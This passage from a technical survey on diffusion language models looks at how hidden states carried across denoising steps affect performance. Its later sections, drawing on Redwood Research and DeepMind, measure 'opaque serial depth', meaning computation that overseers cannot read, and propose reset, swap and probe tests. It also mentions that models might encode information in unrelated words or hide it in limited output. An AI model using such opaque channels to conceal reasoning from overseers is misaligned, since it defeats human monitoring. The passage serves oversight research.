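To test whether extra training explained Loopholing's gains, Jo and colleagues trained a plain MDLM for twice as many steps, matching Loopholing's number of forward passes. The MDLM's generative perplexity barely changed (108.22), but its test perplexity fell to 22.54, nearly halfway to Loopholing's 21.90.

Test perplexity doesn't measure the effect of carrying a hidden state over from an earlier canvas, because Jo and colleagues score a masked text by running the network twice on that same text, as in training. A second pass of a plain masked model would only repeat the first, so the improvement that remains after matching the training effort comes from a second pass that builds on the first. This is extra depth, but only one pass of it, on an unchanged canvas.

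The Loopholing paper tests whether the hidden state matters, or whether feeding back anything would help as much, by training a version that passes on a token sampled from the prediction instead. After 200,000 training steps, generative perplexity was 103.52 for MDLM, 93.71 with the sampled token and 55.04 with the hidden state. Most of the gain depends on feeding back a dense vector. The experiment doesn't establish whether that vector has to be a hidden state, because no version fed back the word probabilities. Soft-masking does feed them back, and its test perplexity was slightly better than Loopholing's.

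Jo and colleagues also added the path to an autoregressive model, so that each token's pass received the hidden state from the token before. Test perplexity improved a little, from 17.27 to 16.57, but generative perplexity barely changed, from 34.40 to 34.21. They explain that an autoregressive model loses less at each sampling step because it predicts one token from a fixed context. Its KV cache also already stores most of what earlier passes computed. In such a model, the path mainly lets results from late layers return to the early layers, which helped very little on ordinary text. This favors the view that Loopholing mostly spares a masked model from recomputing its guesses, at least when the task is to write web text.

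Resetting the hidden state during generation is the ablation that separates the two explanations most directly. In runs of 1,024 steps, Jo and colleagues replaced the carried state every k steps with one computed afresh from the current canvas. Generative perplexity kept improving as k grew, so the carried state holds something that a single pass over the canvas doesn't recover. If the path only saved the network one pass of guessing, the fresh state would have worked just as well.

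The hidden state could be carrying a calculation that advances with each step, a set of guesses refined over many passes, or an early choice of topic that keeps the text consistent. A stricter control would rebuild the state by running as many passes over the current canvas as went into the old state. If the rebuilt state did as well, the path would be saving work that the network could redo from the text. Worse results would mean that the old state held information from earlier steps that the text no longer shows. Jo and colleagues also ran the reset only on web text, not on Countdown, where a correct answer depends on several calculations done in order.

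Training also affects what the hidden state holds. Rozonover and colleagues point out that Loopholing and RCD train a model to use a carried state but not to write a useful one, while their own method, Relay, and a related design called MetaState train both. A carried state can help even without training to write it. In one of their experiments on hard Sudoku puzzles, a small model carried its hidden state behind a stop-gradient, so no training signal shaped the state for later steps. It solved 58.4% of the puzzles and needed 7.6 passes per puzzle, compared with 38.7% and 12.5 passes for the same training without the state.

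## Can a model be trained to write for its later steps?

To use a carried state, a model must be able to write to it and read from it. In the problem 17 × 6 + 5, the first pass has to write 102 to the state, even though this may not help its own predictions. The second pass then has to read 102 from the state and add 5.

The stop-gradient that Jo and colleagues use in Loopholing trains the model to read the vector from the previous pass, but not to write it. Both passes share the same weights, so the vector still changes during training, but it isn't optimized to help the next pass. Hu and colleagues considered training reading and writing together in RCD by letting the learning signal cross steps (backpropagation through time), but judged this too computationally demanding and unstable. Relay and MetaState, both from 2026, do use backpropagation through time.

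### How Relay trains the writer

Relay generates text almost exactly as Loopholing does. Each pass adds the rescaled last hidden state of the previous pass to the embeddings of the canvas. That hidden state is therefore used both to predict the missing words and to carry information to the next pass.

The difference lies in training, which follows a run of the sampler instead of masking text at random:

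1. Start from a canvas of masks and a state of zeros.
2. Run the network and compare its predictions at every mask with the correct text.
3. Let the model's confidence decide which masks to fill, but fill them with the correct tokens.
4. Run the network on the new canvas with the state from the pass before, and compare again.
5. Send the learning signal from both comparisons back through both passes and update the weights. Then continue from the same canvas and state until no masks remain.

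Rozonover and colleagues force in the correct tokens because a wrong one can't be repaired during training. The model therefore trains on error-free canvases, but in use it has to work with its own mistakes. They also treat the choice of positions as fixed, so the gradient flows only through the hidden state.

If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the prediction errors of two successive passes and $h_1$ is the state that passes between them, the gradient for the weights $\theta$ again has a part for reading and a part for writing:

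$$\frac{d(L_1+L_2)}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{predict well from the state received}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial h_1}\cdot\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{write a more useful state}}$$

A stop-gradient removes the writing term, which measures how changing $h_1$ would reduce the next pass's error and how the weights would have to change to produce that change in $h_1$.

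### Most of the gain on Sudoku comes from reading

The hard Sudoku puzzles mentioned above come from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection with 17 clues per puzzle, the fewest that can determine a unique solution. Rozonover and colleagues used it to test each ingredient of Relay in a model with four layers and about 7 million parameters. The table gives averages over three training runs for models that use the same embeddings for input and output.

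| Training | Puzzles solved | Network passes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random masks | 20.3% | 13.8 |
| Rollouts (training along a run), no carried state | 38.7% | 12.5 |
| Rollouts, carried state with stop-gradient | 58.4% | 7.6 |
| Full Relay | 62.7% | 7.4 |

The carried state adds 24 points to what rollouts achieve alone. About 20 of those points come without any learning signal passing from one step to another, and training the step that writes the state adds the other four or so. With separate input and output tables, that training added less than three points, which is within the variation between runs.

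Training already pushes the hidden state at an empty cell to predict the digit there, so the state probably reflects which digits are still possible. That information is useful to the next pass, which may be why an untrained message helps so much. The same may hold for language. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports cosine similarities of roughly 0.96 to 0.99 between LLaDA's final hidden states at neighboring steps. The old state is close to what the next pass will compute, so it gives that pass a good starting point.

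Training the writer changed the model's behavior. At the same confidence setting, full Relay filled more cells per pass than the stop-gradient version, yet more of its finished boards were legal, meaning that no row, column or box repeated a digit. On puzzles that need no trial and error, 74.8% of full Relay's boards were legal, against 70.7% for the stop-gradient version.

How the state enters the network mattered at least as much. In a single-run comparison, the model solved 65.1% of puzzles when the state was added to the embeddings, 62.3% when it passed through a small extra network, and 46.9% when the embeddings attended to it. Attention did worse than simple addition with a stop-gradient, which reached 60.4%.

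Letting the learning signal cross more than two passes didn't improve accuracy, which was 64.8% with two passes, 64.4% with three and 63.6% with four. The gradients also grew about threefold from two passes to four, and one of the six four-pass runs diverged. Sudoku may be a poor test of longer horizons, however, because a deduction about one cell is useful right away. A two-pass horizon gives no direct reward for storing a number that the model won't need until five steps later.

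### Relay on code

Rozonover and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Fast-dLLM v2 for 200 updates on code and math. The state passes between steps only within the block being written, so the cache of finished blocks stays exact. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more tests for each answer.

| Training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Passes | MBPP | MBPP+ | Passes |
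|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.4 | 35.4 | 178.1 | 46.8 | 39.7 | 133.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.4 | 34.1 | 130.7 | 43.9 | 38.1 | 84.8 |
| Rollouts, no carried state | 42.7 | 39.6 | 118.4 | 46.6 | 39.9 | 76.6 |
| Carried state with stop-gradient | 38.4 | 35.4 | 104.4 | 43.1 | 39.2 | 80.1 |
| Full Relay | 42.1 | 37.2 | 88.3 | 46.6 | 41.5 | 78.8 |

Rollouts without carried state match or beat Relay on every accuracy score except MBPP+, one of four. The difference is one problem on HumanEval and four on HumanEval+. Relay's clearest advantage is speed on HumanEval, where it needs 25% fewer passes than rollouts alone, but on MBPP it needs slightly more. The paper's headline figure of up to 32% lower latency is a reduction in passes relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

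The stop-gradient version did worse here than rollouts alone on all four accuracy scores, the opposite of the Sudoku result. One possible reason is the mismatch that Hu and colleagues described between a large model's hidden states and its input embeddings. With a stop-gradient, the model can adapt to this mismatch only by changing how it reads the carried states, but when the gradient crosses steps, it can also change how it writes them. However, the table gives no spread across runs, and training was short, at 200 updates.

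Backpropagation through time did not increase peak memory, which was 20.1 GiB with Relay and 21.2 GiB with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning already processes a doubled batch in this model, so Relay's two passes fit in the memory that one pass took before.

### MetaState adds a memory to a frozen model

Relay changes all the model's weights and carries one vector per position. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaState*, leave the weights of LLaDA and Dream untouched and attach a separate memory of 64 slots, each with 1,024 numbers. At 16 bits per number, this holds about a million bits, however long the text is. The added parts amount to about 0.6% of the model's parameters, and there are three of them:

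- The Injector runs before the model. Each position on the canvas attends to the slots, and the Injector adds the result to that position's embedding.
- The Mixer runs after the model. Each slot attends to the final hidden states at all positions and collects new content.
- The Updater decides how much of that content to keep.

The Updater's rule, applied separately to each number in each slot, is

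$$s_{\text{new}} = (1-z)\,s_{\text{old}} + z\,\tilde{s}$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is a candidate computed from the old memory and the new content, and the gate z lies between 0 and 1. With z near 0, the memory can hold a value unchanged for many steps, which Relay can do only by computing it afresh in every pass.

Training begins with one pass that fills the memory, followed by four passes that reveal the correct tokens in random order. Gradients flow back through all four, so the added parts learn both to store information and to use it. Using three or five of these revealing passes instead of four changed average accuracy by less than a point.

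MetaState raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across math and coding tests, with gains of 6.2 points on the base models, which have no instruction training, and 2.9 on the instruction-tuned ones. Part of the larger gain may come not from memory but from the added parts learning some of what instruction tuning teaches. In a test on GSM8K, MetaState cut the passes per answer from 156 to 79 for the base version of Dream and from 154 to 100 for that of LLaDA, close to the 70 and 101 that the instruction-tuned versions take without any memory. Xia and colleagues also compared MetaState with LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through small additions to its weights, using the same data. LoRA gained 0.7 points on average and MetaState 2.6, but this comparison covered only the instruction-tuned models.

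Two ablations bear on reading and writing. The table averages four tests for each instruction-tuned model.

| Version | Dream | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 56.7 | 44.6 |
| Full MetaState | 59.9 | 47.3 |
| Memory kept, but no learning signal across steps | 58.1 | 46.0 |
| Memory reset at every step | 59.3 | 35.9 |

Both models keep about half of the gain when trained without a learning signal across steps. Learning to write for later steps therefore accounts for a larger share of the gain than it did on Sudoku, though the differences are a point or two. On Dream, resetting the memory at every step removes little of the gain, so most of the gain can't come from information carried between steps. On LLaDA, the same reset pushes accuracy far below that of the plain model. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that LLaDA relies more on the memory, but it also shows that the added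 parts can lower accuracy when the memory is empty.

### Newer methods that keep the stop-gradient

Not all later work uses backpropagation through time. Zhong and colleagues carry LLaDA's last hidden state into the first layer of the next pass and train over consecutive passes, with a stop-gradient between them. For the instruction-tuned model with 256-token answers and one step per token, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.6% to 83.5%. When they trained only the added parts, accuracy reached 80.1%. Most of the gain therefore required changes to LLaDA itself, which may have learned to use the carried state or learned from the new examples.

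In *On-Policy Residual Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, Yu, Jian and colleagues (2026) argue that the source of the training states matters most. A carried state affects which tokens the model writes, and those tokens affect the next state, so states saved from an older version of the model soon stop resembling those the current model produces. Their method, ORL, has the current model generate answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on the exact canvases and carried vectors from those runs, holding each vector fixed. The vector is a soft embedding, as in DiffusionGemma. A second objective trains each step to be more certain than the one before.

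ORL shapes the message indirectly. The soft embedding is computed from the model's predictions, and training pushes those predictions toward the finished answer, so the message becomes a better and more decisive draft. Training doesn't reward the model for including anything else the next pass might need. ORL raised the number of tokens written per pass by 2.5 to 6.2 times on a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.1 to 1.2 times on DiffusionGemma.

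In *Time-Anchored Diffusion Language Models*, Paul, Rout and colleagues (2026) try to produce a state that stays useful for several steps. The compute-heavy middle part of the network runs only every few steps. The steps in between reuse its saved output, which a small module corrects for changes in the canvas. The learning signal from a later step can reach the network that produced the saved output, so the design can train that network to write for later steps. On DiffusionGemma, however, Paul and colleagues froze the model and trained only the small module, which reads the saved output. This raised throughput by 49% to 79%. The saved output re-enters the network at the same height where it left, so, like the cached keys and values discussed earlier, it adds no depth.

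### What does a trained memory hold?

Rozonover and colleagues leave the question of what the relay state encodes to future work. Xia and colleagues began to examine what the memory in MetaState encodes. On GSM8K problems, they trained a linear scorer to rank candidate numbers using only the memory. The candidates included numbers from the question, numbers already on the canvas, decoys and the intermediate results of the correct solution. They measured the ranking by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 when the right number comes first, 0.5 when it comes second, and so on.

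For intermediate results that were not yet visible in the text, the memory scored 0.59 on LLaDA and 0.55 on Dream. The best control, which ignored the memory's contents, scored 0.36 and 0.35. The memory therefore contains some intermediate results before they appear in the text, so an overseer reading only the text would miss them at that point. The signal was weaker for the model's own final answer (0.32 against 0.22 on LLaDA).

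The probe doesn't show where those numbers came from. The frozen model might compute them in any single pass over the same canvas, and the controls did not include its ordinary hidden states. The probe also doesn't show that the model uses the numbers after the Injector passes them on. A separate check on part of GSM8K suggests that the memory mostly helps the model keep results it can already reach. Xia and colleagues found that a correct answer appeared in the model's full guess at some step in 79% of runs, with or without MetaState, while the share of runs that ended on the correct answer rose from 63% to 66% with MetaState.

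## How much hidden serial computation does each design allow?

MetaState's memory held some intermediate results before they appeared in the text. Researchers at Google DeepMind and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, have adapted circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, to study how long a chain of such unwritten results could get.

A circuit breaks a computation into small operations called gates, with one gate's output feeding the next. In the version Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, a gate can add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a simple function to one. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would determine the running time, however many gates there were.

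Adding eight numbers takes seven additions. Doing them one after another takes seven steps, but adding the numbers in pairs, then the pair sums in pairs, then the last two sums takes only three rounds. Depth is the number of rounds needed when every step that isn't waiting for an earlier result runs at once, so a sum of n numbers has depth $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$. In 17 × 6 + 5, the addition has to wait for the product. Depth therefore separates work that a wide network can do all at once from work that it must do in order. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve certain planning problems with uncertain outcomes, although an ordinary program can solve them in polynomial time.

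Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without this limit, a shallow circuit could compute any function using a giant lookup table of every input and its answer.

### A network of depth 9

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through an example network with one input number, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, follows each hidden layer.

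| Layer | What each neuron does | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight, apply ReLU | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply four inputs by weights, add the products, apply ReLU | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply four inputs by weights, add the products | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The total depth is 9, although the network performs 47 operations. Doubling the width of both hidden layers raises the operations to 159 but the depth only to 11, because each of the two sums needs one more round. A third hidden layer of four neurons would add 4 to the depth, so adding layers increases depth much faster than adding width.

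Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. Researchers instead write down one circuit that computes the same function and measure its longest path, so published depths are upper bounds.

### Where the count restarts

Opaque serial depth applies this measure to the parts of a computation that a person can't read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a whole run of a model as one large circuit and mark the points that count as interpretable, always including the prompt and the final output. For each marked point u, let $f^u$ be the function that computes u from the marked points before it. Then

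$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u} \text{Depth}(f^u)$$

so the measure is the longest stretch of computation between one readable point and the next.

Take a transformer with L layers, N positions and D numbers in each hidden state. The feed-forward part of a layer computes sums over roughly D numbers, which takes depth proportional to log D. Attention also computes sums of that kind, plus one sum over all N positions, which takes log N. A layer therefore has depth $O(\log N + \log D)$, and a pass through all the layers has depth

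$$d = O\big(L(\log N + \log D)\big)$$

In a diffusion model with a token-only state, every canvas is a marked point if tokens and masks count as interpretable. Any path from one canvas to the next goes through a single pass, so the count restarts at every step and the opaque depth stays at d, however many steps the sampler takes. If the carried state includes an opaque vector, a path can go through that vector from each pass into the next. The depths then add up:

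$$\underbrace{d + d + \dots + d}_{T \text{ steps}} = O\big(T L(\log N + \log D)\big)$$

The sampler adds a little depth at each step. For example, picking the most likely of 262,144 tokens takes 18 rounds of comparisons. Caches add no depth as long as each layer reads only entries from its own height in the network, but in the shared caches that MBaert describes, the chain of serial computation can grow with every token.

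Nathan Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research give a formula for actual numbers in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. For a standard transformer with hidden states of d numbers and a sequence of S positions, one pass has depth of roughly

$$L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

The logarithms come from the sums in each layer. The 17 covers single operations and two assumptions: attention heads with 128 numbers each, and a feed-forward part four times as wide as the hidden state. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 4,096 positions, both logarithms are 12, which gives

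$$32 \times (48 + 12 + 17) = 2{,}464$$

A token-only model of this size has an opaque depth of about 2,464, regardless of the number of denoising steps. If the model carries an opaque state between steps, the bound for 64 steps is 64 × 2,464 = 157,696. Doubling the number of steps would double this bound, while doubling the number of positions would add only 32 to the depth of each pass, or about 1.3%.

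For comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open models that write out a chain of thought. They estimate that the depth of ordinary transformers will double every three to four years if past trends continue. At that rate, a 64-fold increase would take about two decades. A developer could get the same increase at once by adding an opaque vector to a 64-step diffusion model.

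Depths from different papers are not comparable. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at DeepMind calculated a depth of 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic tool, while Sheffield and colleagues got 1,954. Sheffield's gates can apply any function to two 32-bit values, so one gate can do the work of several of DeepMind's.

### More steps on a readable canvas

A token-only model can still do more serial computation by taking more steps. To compute (17 × 6 + 5) × (8 − 3), one step can write 102 (17 × 6) and 5 (8 − 3) on the canvas together, the next can write 107, and a third can write 535. Each step builds on the one before, but an overseer can read every intermediate result.

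*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that with a fixed number of denoising steps, a masked diffusion model can solve only what a single pass of a standard transformer can. If the number of steps grows as $(\log N)^k$ for an input of length N, and the canvas grows polynomially, the model can solve exactly the problems that can be solved by circuits with depth proportional to $(\log N)^k$ and gates that take any number of inputs. Problems that split into independent parts suit these models better than chain of thought, which has to write out the parts one at a time.

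The proofs use an idealized model that chooses which positions to fill and can refill them later. Choosing matters because a model that fills positions at random and predicts each one perfectly must be able to predict the final answer directly from the question, so it can't solve any problem that needs more than one pass. This is the same perfect predictor that loses nothing by discarding its hidden states. Svete and Sabharwal also find that the canvas limits how much information each step can pass to the next, so the model needs extra positions to store intermediate results.

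*LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares models that cannot change a token once they have chosen it with models that can. It proves that a masked model with constant-size blocks, taking a number of steps proportional to log n, can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits with majority-vote gates can solve. A random-token model with an equally small workspace can evaluate nested true-or-false expressions, which takes depth proportional to log n, if it can make polynomially many revisions.

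The two theorems give the designs very different numbers of steps, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. Svete and Sabharwal's masked model can also evaluate such expressions, in only about log N steps, because its canvas is much larger. Rewriting lets a model reuse space on its canvas, so it can do the same computation with a smaller one.

Zhou and colleagues apply the idea by giving a masked model a second row of draft tokens, which it revises several times before it commits any word to the canvas. This beat ordinary masked fine-tuning by an average of 11.4 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 7.7 on Qwen3-8B across eight benchmarks. The extra revisions also use extra computation, so the gain can't all be attributed to rewriting. If the drafts count as readable text and the overseer saves every draft and canvas, the opaque depth stays close to one pass.

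### Redwood's test for a readable state

All these depths depend on which points count as interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues set four conditions:

1. Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material, such as text or code, at that point.
2. The point outputs only tokens that got their meaning from that training, or markers with an assigned meaning, such as an end-of-text symbol. Developers haven't added new symbols or vectors.
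3. Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.
4. No learning signal passes back through the point to earlier computation.

They name the resulting measure NLS depth, for the "natural-language-rooted" points that separate one stretch of the circuit from the next.

Without the third condition, a developer could pass the test by training a model to convert its hidden states into long passages of text and back again at every step. Every pass would start and end with words, but the words would only encode the hidden states. The condition also rules out adding up the embeddings of several sampled tokens and feeding in the sum, because the model never saw such sums in pretraining.

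Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't break any of the conditions, even if it garbles the chain of thought, so a low NLS depth doesn't guarantee that the text is legible. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that a developer can work out a model's depth from its design and training plan before training starts.

### Applying the test to each carried state

Sheffield and colleagues rate LLaDA and Dream low, and Plaid, CADD and DiffusionGemma high. The other entries in the table follow from their conditions. The last column counts network passes because the networks differ in size.

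| Design | What passes between steps | Readable under the test? | Longest opaque chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, LLaDA, Dream | Tokens and masks | Yes | 1 pass |
| DiffusionGemma | Tokens and soft embeddings | No | Up to 48 passes |
| Plaid | Noisy embeddings | No | 1 pass per step |
| CADD | Tokens, masks and noisy vectors | No | 1 pass per step |
| Loopholing | Tokens, masks and hidden states | No | 1 pass per step |
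| LaDiff | Compressed latents, then tokens and masks | Only the tokens and masks | About 201 passes |
| DiLaDiff | Compressed latents, then tokens and masks | Only the tokens and masks | About 11 passes |
| LaDiR | Compressed latents | No | About 350 passes for seven blocks |

Soft embeddings fail the second condition because an average of word embeddings isn't a token, and the feedback in soft-masking and RCD fails for the same reason. Hidden states, which are even less connected to the vocabulary, fail it too. Relay and MetaState also break the fourth condition because gradients flow across steps during training, while Loopholing uses a stop-gradient. In DiffusionGemma and Relay, the hidden serial computation ends with each canvas or block, because only finished tokens pass to the next one.

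LaDiff's chain has 200 passes that produce the latents, plus the decoder's first pass. After that, the decoder carries only tokens and masks from one step to the next, so the count restarts at each step. DiLaDiff uses distillation to cut the latent passes to 10, so its chain is far shorter than LaDiff's, though its state is just as hard to read. LaDiR's chain continues from block to block without being converted to text, so it grows with the length of the reasoning. Its count of 350 passes is based on 50 denoising steps per block.

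The test is strict enough that the main version of CADD fails it, even though an overseer could rebuild every vector from saved words and random draws. Each vector blends the embeddings of words chosen at successive steps, and the third condition rules out such sums.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more lenient. They consider the intermediate steps of text diffusion interpretable because training usually applies one denoising step and pushes its output to match real text or its embeddings. They consider these steps more interpretable than the chain of thought of reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has also shaped. They also count mixtures of tokens as interpretable, at least in autoregressive models whose training hasn't changed. By this reasoning, an ordinary self-conditioned model would have a low depth. Relay, however, runs several steps in training before comparing the output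 with real text, which they say would also shape the intermediate states to be useful to later steps.

Engels and colleagues calculate that DiffusionGemma's opaque depth is either 28.6 or 1.1 times that of the matching autoregressive model, depending on this choice. The larger figure assumes all 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that techniques for reading the vectors can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect these techniques to work less well as models grow.

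### Readable in name only

A canvas of thousands of tokens can pass the test and still be hard to follow. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that reasoning in diffusion models will be much less legible than an ordinary chain of thought, because the whole text changes at once and the intermediate versions may look garbled. They expect this difference in legibility to grow if developers train diffusion models with a lot of reinforcement learning.

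Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a related example of two successive canvases, the first containing "The answer is 8" and the second "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its guess but can't tell why.

Sheffield and colleagues therefore discuss a stricter rule, under which a pass could output only a small amount of text, such as a sentence but not 10,000 tokens. They present this as a way to rate token-only diffusion as high in hidden serial computation. Whether a model satisfies the rule depends on what counts as output. LLaDA might satisfy it when it writes one token per pass, but a model that can rewrite 256 positions at every step would not. They left the rule out of their main definition because they don't expect it to make a difference at present. They also mention that limiting the output might encourage a model to hide information in the few tokens it has.

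### A bound on what is possible

Opaque serial depth measures the longest chain of hidden computation a design permits, but a model may use a much shorter one. Training on ordinary text may never reward a chain of 64 passes. Most of the evidence on self-conditioning suggests that models use the carried estimate to keep their drafts stable, but the bound would be the same if they used it for hidden planning.

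The measure also doesn't account for how much information a chain can carry. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an autoregressive model, Sheffield and colleagues traced 12,200 units of depth to a repeated rescaling of 16 numbers. The rescaling has no learned parameters and couldn't support any hidden reasoning, and they call the high score a flaw in their definition. The problem is larger for diffusion models, where a soft-masked blank that passes on one likely word and a weight gets the same count per step as a hidden state of thousands of numbers.

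## How can one test whether the carried state holds more than the text?

Opaque serial depth follows from a model's design, so it can't show what a trained model stores. Researchers have to run the model and examine or change its carried state to find out. The canvas already reveals much of the finished text, so a test has to isolate what the rest of the state adds.

### Information and saved work

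Let C be the prompt and the present canvas, S the rest of the carried state, and Y the text the model goes on to write. The conditional mutual information

$$I(Y; S \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, S)$$

measures, in bits, how much S tells an ideal predictor about Y when the predictor already knows C. The first entropy is the predictor's uncertainty about the later text given the canvas alone, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once it also sees the state.

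For example, a sampler that can remask tokens might work on a canvas with one position. Its first step writes A or B with equal probability, its second step masks the letter, and its third step fills the blank. The canvas is blank before the third step in every run. If the state has kept the letter and the model writes it back, the canvas alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about the third step's output. The state removes that uncertainty, so I is 1 bit. If the model writes back the original letter only 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and I is 0.53 bits.

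Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6 + 5, the answer is still blank, and the state holds 102. An ideal predictor needs only the prompt to know that the answer is 107. The entropy of the answer is zero with or without the state, so the state adds zero bits. But a network that can't do both the multiplication and the addition in one pass needs the 102, so the state still saves it computation.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in Loopholing and DiffusionGemma. Both start from a state of zeros and compute each new state from the canvas and the old state, without random draws. The complete list of canvases therefore determines the state, so if C included every saved canvas, I would be zero for both models however much hidden computation they did. If C includes only the current canvas, the measure picks up information about the past, such as a removed word or the order in which the sampler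 filled the blanks. It can also pick up random noise. CADD starts each mask with a random vector, which may influence the choice of word even though no computation went into it.

To count saved work as well, one can replace the ideal predictor with the model itself:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p_\theta(y \mid C, S) - \log_2 p_\theta(y \mid C, S')\big]$$

Here y is the correct text and S′ is a substitute for the state. If S′ is a state that the model computes afresh from the canvas, G measures how much the old state helps this particular network. In the arithmetic example, G can be large even though I is zero.

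### Resetting the state

A model with a carried state has also had more training than the model it came from, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the carried state. Zhong and colleagues, who carry LLaDA's last hidden state into the next pass, controlled for this by fine-tuning LLaDA on the same data for the same number of steps without the carried state. The table gives accuracy with 256-token answers and one denoising step per token. SVAMP is a set of short math word problems.

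| Model and test | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With carried state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Countdown | 11.7 | 14.8 | 21.9 |
| Base, GSM8K | 64.8 | 71.3 | 79.2 |
| Base, SVAMP | 80.3 | 82.3 | 82.7 |
| Instruction-tuned, Countdown | 21.5 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| Instruction-tuned, GSM8K | 78.6 | 83.2 | 83.5 |
| Instruction-tuned, SVAMP | 86.7 | 88.7 | 89.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the instruction-tuned model's gain on GSM8K. The carried state adds four points to that model's score on Countdown, and seven or eight points to the base model's scores on Countdown and GSM8K. Zhong and colleagues tried four strengths for the new path and reported the best one in each setting, which slightly favors their method.

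A more direct test changes the state inside one trained model. The simplest version sets S′ to zeros at a single step and continues the run with the same random draws, so that sampling randomness doesn't hide the effect. If the output stays the same, the model didn't need the state at that step.

If replacing the carried state with zeros partway through a run makes the output worse, the reason may be that the model was never trained on such an input. Loopholing suits this test because Jo and colleagues train it without a carried state on one example in ten, at every noise level, so its training covers zeros in the middle of a run. Relay's training starts each run with a state of zeros and a fully masked canvas, so it never pairs zeros with half-written text. In MetaState, resetting the memory at every step pushed LLaDA's accuracy far below its level without any memory, so the drop can't measure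 what the memory had stored. Replacing the state with one computed afresh from the canvas, as Jo and colleagues did in their reset test, avoids giving the model an input it wasn't trained on.

Zeroing the state can also make it look less useful than it is. The next pass writes a new state, and if the canvas holds enough to rebuild the old one, the damage disappears within a step or two. A state that matters only for long calculations would then seem unimportant on easy problems.

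### Swapping states between runs

Swapping the carried state between two runs comes closest to measuring I directly. The runs must reach the same canvas by different routes, which researchers can arrange by forcing words onto the canvas. In one run they write "cat" and "on" first and then both copies of "the", and in the other they reverse the order. Both canvases now read "the cat ▢ on the ▢", but the states have different histories. Researchers then give the second run the first run's state and check whether the second run's predictions for the two blanks move toward those of the first.

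A plain masked model has no carried state to swap, and its predictions already match when the canvas is the same. In a model with a carried state, any change in the predictions after a swap must come from information that isn't on the canvas. The two states may be very similar, as LLaDA's last hidden states are at neighboring steps. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.98 still differ by a fifth of that length, and only a swap can show whether that difference affects the predictions.

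Swapping carried states between runs can also mislead. A state from 50 passes may be more refined than one from five, so the two runs should have the same number of steps. A state from a different canvas may contradict the current text, and the resulting disruption would look like an effect of extra information in the state. Finally, a shift in the predictions shows that the model uses the state, but the content could be harmless, such as an earlier guess at the word "mat".

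No swap test on a diffusion language model seems to have been published, though one result in the Loopholing paper gives a reason to run one. Jo and colleagues fine-tuned a trained Loopholing model for 10,000 steps while backpropagating through several passes. Generative perplexity rose from 49.13 to 83.08 with three passes and to 60.07 with four. They suspect that the model came to depend on particular patterns in the states it produced. If so, swapping states between runs should disturb the fine-tuned model more than the original.

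### Cutting the state down to words

Another test keeps only the part of the state that a person can read and discards the rest. For a soft embedding, this means keeping the few most likely words and recomputing the average. If the model does as well as before, it didn't need the discarded part for the tasks tested. Engels and colleagues, who ran this test on DiffusionGemma, warn that spreading the discarded probability evenly over all other words gives the model an unfamiliar input and may overstate how much discarding information hurts performance.

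The test can also understate the importance of what it removes. If the model needs the discarded part on only three of a thousand problems, the average hardly changes. A person can print the remaining words but may not be able to tell what information they carry, since a model could use an unrelated word as a code.

It isn't obvious which part of a hidden state can be read as words. The differences between the logits of k likely words depend on only k − 1 directions in the vector, so researchers could keep those directions and set everything else to its average over many runs. This works only for a state taken from the top of the network. When Zhong and colleagues applied LLaDA's output projection to lower layers, the early layers predicted few of the final words. Their method carries the top layer's state, but some versions that used other layers scored higher, so developers have a reason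 to carry a state that can't be read this way.

Jo and colleagues separately trained a version of Loopholing that passes on a sampled token instead of the vector. Its weaker results show how well a model can learn to do without the vector, whereas cutting the vector from a finished model would show what that model relies on.

### Probes

A probe is a small network trained to predict something from a model's internal vectors. Researchers could test a carried state by training a probe on it to predict words that the model has not yet written. If the probe succeeds, the state contains information about those words, but the model may not use that information, and the current text may contain it too.

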